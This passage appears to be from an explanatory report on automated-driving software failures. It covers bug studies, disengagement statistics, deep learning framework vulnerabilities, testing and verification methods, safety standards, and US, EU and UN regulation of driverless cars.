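Garcia and colleagues had no category for bad training data or badly trained networks, so their study can't show how often the models were at fault. They found 135 bugs in planning code and 83 in perception code. About 28% of all the bugs directly affected driving, for example by making the car choose a wrong speed or drift out of position in its lane. Only five reports explicitly mentioned safety or security, but Garcia and colleagues think many of the driving bugs were probably dangerous.

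Chen's team, which included Garcia, extended the work to 1,331 fixes made up to November 2023. Changes to path planning accounted for 22.9% of the repairs, and corrections to how data passed through the program accounted for 13.6%. Only 2.3% concerned the interpretation of sensor data. The team counted only fixes confined to a single file, which leaves out the larger repairs. This omission matters because Garcia's team had found that fixing a wrong algorithm took 104 lines on average.

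According to *A Survey on Automated Driving System Testing* (2022), a study of openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system, classified 235 bugs and included a category for model bugs. The code that connects openpilot to different makes of car accounted for 31% of the bugs, and planning and control for 26%. Model, hardware and display bugs made up the other 43%.

All these studies count only mistakes that somebody noticed, reported and fixed in public. If a detector misses pedestrians at dusk, its developers may retrain it and release new weights without anyone filing a bug report. The low share of perception bugs is therefore weak evidence that perception works well.

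### Where the 64% comes from

Road tests seem to show the opposite. In 2018, Banerjee, Jha and colleagues, in *Hands Off the Wheel in Autonomous Vehicles?*, attributed 64% of disengagements to machine learning. A disengagement occurs when a test car's software hands control to the human driver or the driver takes it. California requires companies to report disengagements, though critics cited in VentureBeat's *California DMV releases latest batch of autonomous vehicle disengagement reports* say the definition lets companies withhold some information.

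Banerjee's data covered 5,328 disengagements over 1.1 million miles from September 2014 to November 2016. The team built a dictionary of phrases from the companies' short written explanations, and a program gave each disengagement the fault label that had the most phrases in common with its explanation. For example, "Software module froze" counted as a computing fault, and a car that "didn't see the lead vehicle" counted as a machine learning fault.

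The paper gives its breakdown as percentages for each company, which the table converts into numbers of disengagements. The table omits Tesla because 98% of its reports were too vague to classify.

| Company | Perception | Planning and control | Computing system | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi | 287 | 215 | 70 | 0 |
| Nissan | 67 | 49 | 19 | 0 |
| Volkswagen | 8 | 0 | 216 | 36 |
| Waymo | 248 | 47 | 169 | 0 |
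| Total | 610 | 311 | 474 | 36 |

Perception and planning together account for 921 of the 1,431 disengagements in the breakdown, or 64%. The paper describes this as a share of all disengagements, but the figure appears to cover only about a quarter of them. The breakdown omits the 3,711 disengagements that Mercedes-Benz, Bosch and GM Cruise reported.

The bigger problem is that Banerjee's category is really "machine learning or design", and it includes planners that failed to anticipate another driver and situations the car was not built to handle. The companies had not disclosed how their systems worked, so outsiders could not tell whether a planner was a trained network or ordinary code. Garcia's team describes planning in systems of this kind as solving an optimisation problem under constraints such as the distance to obstacles, which programmers can write by hand. If the planners in the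 table also worked that way, ordinary code and hardware would account for 785 disengagements (55%) and perception for 610 (43%).

Even the perception figure is probably too high, since it includes sun glare, roadworks and a Waymo entry that reads only "Disengage for a recklessly behaving road user". The study is decent evidence that perception was a leading problem in test cars ten years ago, but it doesn't establish that learned models caused most of the problems, and it has little bearing on the cars now carrying passengers.

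### A look inside closed code

Most commercial driving software is secret. Goseva-Popstojanova, Hood and colleagues (2025), in *On the Practices of Autonomous Systems Development*, give this as a reason why so little is known about how companies build autonomous systems, and they rely on an anonymous survey from 2019. The open-source projects Apollo and Autoware may be poor guides to a robotaxi company's code. The company probably has fewer installation problems, because strangers don't have to set up its software on their own machines, and it may use learned models in more places.

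In *From Ambiguous Tickets to Ranked Hypotheses*, Seegers, Kneissl and colleagues (2026) look inside a commercial system. They examined 12 past incidents involving Volvo's driverless mining trucks and describe two in detail.

In the first case, a truck under a reduced speed limit approached a ramp edge that represented a forbidden drop. Its software searched for undrivable ground only below a certain speed. When the truck briefly exceeded that speed, the search switched off and the edge disappeared from the software's representation of the site. In some repeated runs, the truck drove onto the edge. Engineers fixed this by adding a margin around the threshold so that briefly exceeding it no longer stopped the search.

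The other incident happened in a test of rollover protection. The truck was dumping its load on a slope when a safety check correctly stopped it because the trailer was leaning. Someone then restarted the task remotely. This created a new copy of the check, which reported a safe angle until a short timer ran out. The truck finished dumping its load before then, with the trailer still leaning.

Both incidents came from ordinary code that worked in normal conditions and failed after a brief change of speed or a restart. Neither required a neural network to make an error. Seegers and colleagues chose the 12 incidents for variety, so the sample can't show what share of the trucks' faults are of this kind.

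### Memory errors and adversarial examples

Deep learning systems also have the same kinds of security flaws as any large program. Much of a framework's code is in C++, which lets a program write directly to memory. If the code reserves space for 100 numbers and doesn't check how many arrive, a longer input overwrites whatever is stored next to that space. The program may crash, and in the worst case an attacker can take control of it.

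Lai, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *On Security Weaknesses and Vulnerabilities in Deep Learning Systems*, looked for such flaws in five popular frameworks and libraries. They searched the projects' records for keywords and drew on more than 10,360 code changes and 443 entries in the official public catalogue of vulnerabilities. They analysed 3,049 vulnerabilities by hand, of which 2,154 were in TensorFlow, 563 in OpenCV, 217 in PyTorch, 70 in Caffe and 45 in Keras. The official count of TensorFlow vulnerabilities rose from 34 in 2020 to 407 by January 2023.

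That doesn't show that TensorFlow is the least secure of the five. It has the most C and C++ code, about 2.3 million lines, and was the only project that published its own security advisories, so people had more code to examine and more reason to report what they found. The search words also included "crash" and "overflow", which appear in many fixes for bugs nobody could exploit. The 443 official entries are better established than the search results.

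A hostile image could exploit either a memory error in the code or an adversarial weakness in the trained model. A memory error has a specific cause, such as a missing length check. Testers can find it by feeding the program damaged files until it crashes, and the crash helps them locate the faulty code. With an adversarial example, the program runs as written but returns a wrong label, which testers notice only if they already know the right one.

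The repairs differ even more. Once a programmer adds the length check, the code rejects every overlong input at that point. Retraining a network on known adversarial examples changes weights throughout the network. It may correct the network's errors on those pictures but leave other weak spots or create new ones.

A patch works only on devices that receive it, and a car may run an old version of a framework for years. Lai's team included only code changes that came with a fix, so its collection can't show how many known flaws still have no fix.

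### Testing the frameworks inside cars

Older tools for testing deep learning frameworks generate simple artificial networks. Zou's team found that such networks usually can't run in a driving system, because a car's model has to combine camera and lidar data and pass several outputs to later stages. Scalpel instead takes apart the models used in Apollo and Autoware, alters some of the parts and assembles new models from them. It runs each new model on the same driving data in the training framework and in the car's framework. Scalpel records a bug if the car's version crashes, returns something that isn't a number or gives a different result from the training version.

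In Apollo, Scalpel found 16 crashes and 21 cases of invalid or inconsistent output. In Autoware, it found nine crashes and 16 cases of such output. Apollo's developers had confirmed ten of the crashes when the paper came out. The researchers don't report that any of these bugs made a car drive badly, and the models that triggered them were artificial. The inconsistent outputs are still worrying, because a model can pass its tests on the training computer and behave differently in the vehicle. Ma and colleagues had warned of this kind of fault in 2018. Comparing the training and vehicle versions of a model is ordinary engineering and doesn't require understanding its weights.

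### How well can software find the fault?

Researchers have put far more work into making driving systems fail in tests than into finding out why they failed, according to Shaw, Pennada and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Mapping Study on the Debugging of Autonomous Driving Systems*. Part of the reason is that a standard method from other software works badly here. It compares the lines of code that run in failing tests with those that run in passing ones. A simple version gives each line a score:

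*suspicion = f ÷ (f + p)*

Here *f* is the share of failing tests in which the line runs and *p* the share of passing tests. A line that runs in 90% of failures and 10% of passes scores 0.9, and an engineer would look there first. But a driving system calls the same modules hundreds or thousands of times on every trip, whether the trip passes or fails, so most lines have *f* and *p* close to 1 and score about 0.5. The car's actions also change what its sensors detect next, so an early mistake can show up much later as a different one.

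Language models now offer another way to diagnose incidents. For each incident, Seegers and colleagues gave several copies of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 a short report, the truck's recording and the code from before the fix. The copies worked separately, using different methods, and the system ranked an explanation higher if more than one copy had reached it. The researchers withheld the theory of the person who reported the incident from most of the copies, in case it misled them.

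| Result, out of 12 incidents | Several agents | One agent |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty module among the top three suggestions | 11 | 9 |
| Faulty file among the top three | 10 | 8 |
| Faulty function among the top three | 6 | 4 |
| Faulty file in the first suggestion | 8 | 6 |
| Median cost per incident | $8.69 | $0.94 |

With 12 incidents, a difference of two could be due to chance. But hiding the reporter's theory clearly mattered in the ramp incident. The reporter blamed the truck's speed control, and the single agent followed that theory and missed the fault. One of the separate copies traced the fault correctly, though the system ranked its answer only third.

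Two Volvo engineers who knew the real fix judged the agents' top three explanations for each incident. One accepted an explanation in nine incidents and the other in only four. In three incidents the agents named the right file or module but gave no explanation that either engineer accepted. Knowing where to look still saves a lot of time for an engineer who starts from a ticket and several gigabytes of data, but the agents' output isn't yet good enough to support a repair that no human has checked.

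Progress on faults in the trained model is harder to measure because few real examples are usable. *An Empirical Study of the Realism of Mutants in Deep Learning* (Ahmed, Makedonski and Grabowski, 2025) cites work in which researchers could reproduce only about 3% of deep learning faults reported online and 52% of those in curated collections. Even a reproducible fault can be hard to identify exactly. *Real Faults in Deep Learning Fault Benchmarks* (2024) allows for repairs that change several parts of a model at once, and the success of such a repair doesn't show which change was needed.

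Researchers often test their tools on faults they have inserted themselves. Ahmed's team found that faults inserted before training, such as wrong labels, behave more like real faults than changes made directly to the finished weights do. But inserting faults before training takes far longer, because each one requires training the network again.

*TOPOMAP* (De Vita, Humbatova and Tonella, 2026) uses inserted faults to test a tool that groups inputs by their shared features. Choosing the right groups exposed the faults every time with 9% of the test inputs, while a random 9% exposed them 65% of the time. A developer can use such a tool to find which kinds of picture a network gets wrong, but not whether the labels, the learning rate or the number of layers is to blame. That is still much less precise than identifying the faulty function in ordinary code.

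Automatic repair is less advanced. Shaw and colleagues describe methods that adjust only the neurons (small computing units) responsible for a wrong output, without retraining the whole network. They also warn that automatic repairs of ordinary code can fit the test cases too closely and cause new faults elsewhere, and that repairs learned from data carry the same risk. A repaired system may therefore pass the test it used to fail but do little better elsewhere, so engineers need to test it on situations that weren't used in the repair.

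## Why did testing and safety standards not prevent these failures?

Engineers test ordinary software by comparing what it does with a written description of what it should do. Nobody can write a complete description for a network that finds pedestrians, so developers usually set a target score on labelled pictures instead. A model can reach that target and still fail in ways that matter. The main safety standard for car electronics also assumed written requirements. US federal rules allow a company to sell a driverless car without first showing the regulator how well its software drives.

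### What an average leaves out

Suppose a developer requires a model to find 99% of the people in 10,000 test pictures. The table compares two invented models.

| People in the pictures | Pictures | Model A finds | Model B finds |
|---|---|---|---|
| On foot | 9,900 | 9,880 (99.8%) | 9,750 (98.5%) |
| Using a wheelchair | 100 | 20 (20%) | 98 (98%) |
| All | 10,000 | 9,900 (99.0%) | 9,848 (98.5%) |

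Model A meets the target but misses four out of five wheelchair users, so most people would rather have Model B in a car, even though it fails the target.

The obvious fix is to set a separate target for each group. This requires many pictures of rare cases, since by the 3 ÷ *n* rule a model must detect about 300 wheelchair users without a miss before anyone can be confident that it misses fewer than 1%. Engineers also have to think of each group in advance. Uber's engineers had categories for pedestrians and bicycles, but they hadn't planned for a person pushing a bicycle across the middle of a block.

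Official tests can also omit hazards found on real roads. NHTSA's tests of automatic emergency braking included no barriers like the one at Mountain View, so a car could pass all of them and still not brake for such a barrier.

### Neuron coverage

Programmers often measure how thoroughly they have tested ordinary code by coverage, the share of lines that ran during the tests. This hardly works for a neural network, because almost any picture makes the same lines run. In *DeepXplore*, Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017) ran ten random test inputs through each of 15 networks. Every line of code ran each time, but the inputs strongly activated at most 34% of the neurons, and only 2.5% to 3.9% in three driving networks.

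The team therefore proposed a different measure:

*neuron coverage = neurons whose output passes a threshold for at least one test input ÷ all neurons*

Their tool, DeepXplore, looks for inputs that raise this number and also make similar networks disagree. It starts with a picture that several networks label the same way. It then changes the picture in small steps to increase a score:

*score = other networks' confidence in the original label − λ₁ × one network's confidence in it + λ₂ × output of a neuron not yet activated*

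The two λs are weights that the tester chooses. If the networks disagree about the new picture, at least one of them is probably wrong, so nobody has to label it by hand. To keep the pictures realistic, the researchers allowed only a few kinds of change, such as making the whole picture darker or adding black specks that imitate dirt on the lens.

For each driving network, the tool started with 2,000 pictures and found between 1,720 and 1,930 that led to a disagreement. In one example, a network steered left on a bend but right, into the guardrail, when the picture was slightly darker. Retraining networks on the new inputs raised their accuracy by up to 3%.

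DeepXplore is good at finding errors, but that doesn't make neuron coverage a good measure of safety. Starting from 12 pictures, the tool took about 12 seconds to reach 100% coverage of the driving networks, excluding the fully connected layers, which are hard to activate. That is too little testing to show that a car is safe. Pei and colleagues also compared runs on handwritten digits with and without the coverage term. In one pair, including it raised coverage from 69.4% to 70.6% but reduced the number of disagreements between networks from 871 to 776. They argue that the disagreements were more diverse, but they measured diversity by how much the pixels differed from the original picture, which doesn't show that the new pictures revealed different faults.

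Later work cast doubt on neuron coverage as a testing measure. In *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (2020), Harel-Canada and colleagues generated tests that deliberately increased coverage, and found that higher coverage led to fewer detected defects and less natural pictures. An inactive neuron doesn't indicate where to look for a bug as clearly as a line of ordinary code that never ran.

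Comparing networks can miss mistakes, because networks trained on similar pictures can all make the same one. Pei and colleagues blame the Google bus collision and the Tesla crash at Williston on cases missing from the companies' test sets. This is doubtful for at least the Williston crash, because the main gap was in what the system was designed to do.

### Simulators

A simulator lets engineers test dangerous situations without endangering anyone. They can simulate a child running out from behind a van a thousand times, varying the speed or lighting each time.

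The number of combinations grows fast but is often manageable. Ten features with five settings each, such as five levels of rain and five walking speeds, make about 9.8 million scenarios. If each takes a minute to simulate, a thousand computers can run them all in a week. It is harder to choose the right ten features and to make the simulated sensor data realistic enough. For example, Volvo's simulation of the Tempe crash assumed perfect sensors, so it couldn't reveal a problem with detecting Herzberg in the dark.

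Simulation is these companies' best-known testing method, although the replays that Google and Uber described came after their crashes. There is little public evidence that carmakers use neuron coverage to decide whether a driving system is ready.

### Mathematical proof

Formal verification means proving that a program behaves correctly for every input in a given range, including untested ones. In *Reluplex* (2017), Katz and colleagues did this for networks that advise aircraft on avoiding collisions. They checked, for example, that the network advises a strong right turn when another aircraft is near and approaching from the left.

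Each of those networks had 300 neurons, each either on or off, so there were up to 2³⁰⁰ possible combinations, or about 2 followed by 90 zeros. The method rules out most of these without checking them individually, but the work can still grow very quickly with the size of the network. Newer tools can handle much larger networks, but they usually check narrower claims, such as that no small change to a particular picture alters its label.

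A proof also requires an exact specification, which faster computers won't provide. The aircraft networks took five numbers as input, including the distance to the other aircraft, so the researchers could state exactly what "near" and "from the left" meant. A driving network takes camera pixels, and no formula defines which pixels show a pedestrian.

Engineers can still prove safety properties of the later stages of driving software, where the inputs are positions and speeds. Mobileye, the company whose cameras misread the taped speed limit sign, published rules for these stages in 2017, called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety. One rule gives the gap a car must keep to stop in time even if the car ahead brakes hard. The guarantee holds only if the software has detected the car ahead and judged its distance and speed correctly. Such a guarantee would not have saved Herzberg unless Uber's software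 had also predicted that she would cross.

### Testing again after every change

Software engineers rerun old tests after each change. They have to be stricter about this with a neural network because retraining can change every weight, and therefore any output, whereas a programmer who edits one function has some idea of what else the edit could affect.

If the old version of the software handles 9,800 of 10,000 recorded scenes correctly and the new one handles 9,850, the new version may have fixed 50 scenes and broken none, or fixed 150 and broken 100. The total is the same either way, so engineers have to compare the versions scene by scene and decide whether any new failures are unacceptable. Replaying stops for school buses before release could have caught Waymo's school-bus fault if the recordings included situations in which the software classified the car as blocking the bus.

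### Four standards for the same car

Engineering standards are meant to make such work systematic. The table lists the four that matter most for automated driving and pairs each with a case where it could have helped.

| Standard | First published | What it adds | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | 2011 | Protection against faults in electronics and software | Driving code that cleared the wrong set of signals |
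| ISO 21448 | 2019, full standard 2022 | Harm when nothing has broken, including foreseeable misuse | Autopilot driving under a crossing truck |
| UL 4600 | 2020 | A safety case for the whole autonomous product | A remote agent's wrong answer about a school bus |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | 2024 | Requirements, data, testing and monitoring for AI in road vehicles | Labels that kept changing in Tempe |

Under ISO 26262, engineers list what could go wrong if a part malfunctions. They rate each hazard by how bad the injury could be, how often the situation arises and how easily the driver could prevent harm. The rating determines how strict the work must be. For software, the strictest levels call for tracing every requirement to the code that fulfils it and the tests that check it.

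Salay and colleagues showed in 2017 why ISO 26262, the safety standard for road vehicle electronics, suits learned components badly. No specific code corresponds to the requirement "detect pedestrians", so engineers cannot trace the requirement to its implementation. Code coverage, which the standard also uses, reaches 100% after a few images. The standard's concept of a malfunction also fits poorly, because a network can miss a pedestrian even when the hardware and code work as intended. The standard is still useful for the parts around the network, such as the brakes, and for hardware faults that could corrupt the network's weights.

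ISO 21448 covers harm from a system that works as designed but whose design isn't good enough. It also covers misuse that a company can reasonably foresee, so it applies to Tesla's and Ford's weak checks on drivers. Engineers using the standard sort situations by whether they are hazardous and whether they are known. They then try to make the known hazards safe and find the unknown ones, but they can't count how many remain undiscovered.

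ISO/PAS 8800 extends both standards to AI and covers how to specify, check and maintain training data. A team following it should have to explain why its training images represent the roads where the car will drive. This directly addresses gaps like the green bananas missing from the fruit scale's training data, but the team still has to think of such cases.

Most of these documents came too late for the early crashes. Only ISO 26262 existed when Uber's car hit Herzberg, and it was written for production cars, not prototypes. The standards are also voluntary in the United States. Their absence is a partial but weak excuse for Uber and Tesla, which didn't need a standard to know that operators look at their phones or that a system meant for motorways shouldn't work everywhere.

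### What a safety case can and cannot do

UL 4600, which Phil Koopman helped write, requires a company to state why it believes its vehicle is acceptably safe, break that claim into smaller ones and give evidence for each. The standard does not set a minimum level of driving performance.

For school buses, the main claim might be that the car stays stopped until the bus turns off its signals. This holds only if the car recognises the signals, no other driving rule overrides the stop, and no remote assistant can send the car on by mistake. An assessor checking the last condition would ask for evidence about the remote assistants in Michigan, which testing the software alone would not have provided.

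The quality of a safety case depends on the people who write and challenge it. Britain's Royal Air Force had a safety case for its Nimrod patrol aircraft, but in 2006 a Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. In *The Nimrod Review* (2009), Charles Haddon-Cave found that the safety case was full of errors and missed the dangers it should have identified. The people preparing it had assumed that the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades. A robotaxi company could easily make the same mistake after its cars have driven millions of miles safely.

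### What the NTSB asked for after Tempe

In December 2019, the NTSB recommended that NHTSA require every company testing a developmental driving system on public roads to submit a safety self-assessment (NTSB, 2019). These assessments were voluntary under NHTSA's guidance at the time. The NTSB also recommended that NHTSA then judge whether each company's plan had adequate safeguards, including ways of monitoring the operator.

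The NTSB asked Arizona to require an application from each company, with a plan for handling crashes and inattentive operators, and to have experts evaluate the application before the state grants a permit. It also asked the association of state motor vehicle agencies to encourage other states to do the same.

The NTSB asked only for a written plan and a competent review of it, not for proof that a car was safer than a human driver. Uber's plan would have had to explain what would happen if the car's only operator stopped watching the road.

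Uber had made many of the necessary changes before the letters went out. NHTSA's main new requirement, the 2021 crash reporting order, doesn't satisfy the recommendations. It can help the agency find a pattern, as it did with Autopilot, but companies file the reports after a crash, so the order can't stop a poorly planned test from starting.

### The Cybercab audit

US law doesn't require approval before a car goes on sale. NHTSA sets performance standards, manufacturers certify that their vehicles meet them, and the agency investigates if it suspects they don't. The standards cover equipment such as brakes, lights and mirrors. In 2026 the agency said it was still developing requirements for how automated vehicles behave in real traffic, according to EV Wire.

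Tesla's Cybercab, a robotaxi without a steering wheel, pedals or mirrors, has tested how much this arrangement allows. On 3 September 2026 Tesla put a small number into commercial service in Austin and told NHTSA that they met all applicable standards. The agency opened an audit of an estimated 1,000 vehicles the same day. According to NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026), the audit will consider how far Tesla relied on its decision that some standards don't apply to such a car.

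A week later NHTSA sent Tesla 21 requests for information, which the company had to answer under oath. One concerned a standard under which the brakes "shall be activated by means of a foot control". In another, NHTSA asked whether Tesla had fitted temporary controls to certify the car. Tesla asked for eight more weeks and got until 30 October. *Tesla Swears Cybercab Meets Federal Safety Standards* (Rivers, 2026) reports that the public version of Tesla's answer is one sentence, in which the company declares the entire file confidential.

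Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, asked NHTSA for an exemption for its own car without a steering wheel and received one in July, with a limit of 2,500 cars a year (Popa, 2026, *Zoox wins first US approval to charge for no-wheel robotaxi rides*). Tesla argues that the Cybercab already complies and needs no exemption, which would also have limited production (Axios, 2026, *Tesla's Cybercab triggers regulatory game of chicken*).

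Stan (2026), in *Tesla self-certified the Cybercab. NHTSA is now investigating*, points out that carmakers in the United States normally certify their own cars, as Tesla did, and that NHTSA is already proposing to drop the brake pedal requirement for cars that only software can drive. The requirement looks outdated for such cars, but NHTSA says that existing standards remain in force until it finishes changing them, so a company that skips a rule because it expects the rule to change is still breaking it.

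The audit's findings will provide little evidence about whether the Cybercab drives safely. Tesla could show that all the car's equipment complies and the car could still fail to stop for a school bus, while the agency could find a violation in a car that drives well. NHTSA still depends on its power to investigate defects and order recalls to address unsafe driving, and it normally uses that power after something has gone wrong on the road.

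### Approval in Europe

In the European Union, an authority must approve a fully automated vehicle before it goes on sale. The rules date from 2022, and several address failures that later occurred in the United States. The car must respond appropriately to roadworks and to officers directing traffic. It must also record each request to a remote operator and each reply, along with the software version in use.

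After a crash, the car must aim to stop and may not resume normal driving until its safe condition has been confirmed. The confirmation can come from the car's own checks, so the rule might not have helped in Cruise's case. Cruise's software had misjudged what the car had hit, and a self-check could have made the same error.

The manufacturer must also show that the vehicle is free of unreasonable risk, but it sets the criteria for this itself. In doing so, it must consider any available data on accidents and on the performance of careful human drivers. In its comments on the draft, the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a road safety group, objected to manufacturers setting their own criteria and argued that authorities should set the acceptable level of safety.

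Authorities can set pass and fail criteria when the task is narrow enough. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) added rules for cars that park themselves at up to 30 km/h (19 mph). Under these rules the approval authority sets the criteria, and the tests include stopping for a small object behind a curve, on a ramp and in a parking space. Regulators can list most of what can happen in a car park, but nobody has a comparable list for a city.

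Approval also depends on how well the regulator can resist pressure. In April 2026 the Dutch vehicle authority, the RDW, became the first in Europe to approve Tesla's supervised Full Self-Driving, which is still a driver-assistance system. Tesla had supplied its own safety statistics, which independent researchers called misleading marketing (NL Times, *Researchers say Tesla overstated self-driving safety claim in Dutch approval process*, 2026). The RDW denied that Tesla had given it misleading data (NL Times, *Dutch regulator rejects claims Tesla misled regulators on self-driving safety data*, 2026). Tesla urged the RDW to scale back its review and objected to a €365,000 bill, according to emails obtained by Reuters (Lambert, *Tesla leaned on Dutch regulator to ease its FSD review, emails show*, 2026).

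In November the RDW approved changes Tesla had requested. One lowered the margin by which the software could exceed the speed limit from 50% to 10% (Afonso, *Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%*, 2026). The regulator therefore reviewed the new version before drivers got it, which is an advantage over the American system. The old margin is less reassuring, since it would have let a car drive at 75 km/h in a 50 km/h zone. EU member states may vote on wider approval on 15 December (ETSC, *Q&A*, 2026).

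### The new UN rules

On 24 June 2026 a United Nations forum adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving. Manufacturers must run an audited safety management system, show that their simulators are credible, and monitor and report on their cars once they are on the road. The cars must drive at least as well as a competent human driver, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026).

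The drafters relied more on safety management, a safety case and monitoring than on strict tests with pass marks, according to a session report in *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) from UNECE, the UN commission that hosts the forum. This approach makes sense because nobody can specify every situation, but it depends heavily on how well the authorities can challenge a company's argument that its system is safe.

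The forum adopted the same requirements under two treaties. Under the 1958 treaty, a vehicle approved in one member country can be sold in the others without further checks. The United States, China and Canada belong only to the 1998 treaty, which has no such mutual recognition. Forum official François Guichard expects the rules to take effect in January 2027, according to CTV News, but UN News gave a date about six months earlier.

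| Rules | Before sale | Who decides what counts as safe enough driving |
|---|---|---|
| US federal rules | Manufacturer certifies its own vehicle | No federal driving standard yet |
| EU, fully automated vehicles | Authority approves the vehicle | Manufacturer defines criteria, authority assesses the vehicle |
| EU, automated parking | Authority approves the vehicle | Authority |
| UN Regulation 185 (1958 treaty) | Authority approves the vehicle | Authority judges the safety case against a competent human driver |

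American states can add their own conditions. California requires permits for driverless cars, which let it take Cruise off the road and bar Waymo from freeways.

### Would stricter proof cost lives?

Companies that want lighter rules argue that delaying a safer system leads to more deaths, because human drivers kill about 40,000 people a year in the United States. Kalra and Groves modelled this for RAND in *The Enemy of Good* (2017), comparing allowing driverless cars once they are 10% safer than human drivers with waiting until they are 75% or 90% safer. Earlier introduction saved more lives in most of their scenarios, and over several decades the difference could reach hundreds of thousands of lives.

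The argument is sound if the cars are 10% safer, but somebody has to establish that first. By the formula from RAND's earlier report, confirming a 10% reduction in deaths would take about 51 billion miles of driving. If driverless cars covered a tenth of all miles, being 10% safer or more dangerous than human drivers would mean about 400 fewer or more deaths a year.

Demanding proof from mileage before any deployment would therefore be a mistake. No company could drive the billions of miles required, and the strong evidence that Waymo's cars injure fewer people exists only because regulators let them drive. But critics such as the NTSB are mostly asking for things that are much easier to provide. Writing a plan for inattentive operators takes weeks, and so does having an outside expert review it. Even the carmakers' international association welcomed the UN rules, which require a safety case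 and audits.

Limiting the number of cars is a reasonable compromise, because it lets evidence accumulate while restricting the harm if the cars are worse than expected. The EU allows up to 1,500 registrations a year for each type of fully automated vehicle, although it has begun to lift this limit for automated parking. Waymo's cars each drive roughly 46,000 miles a year. At that rate, 1,500 cars would cover about 70 million miles a year, more than the 50 million in which the IIHS study found a large difference in injuries.
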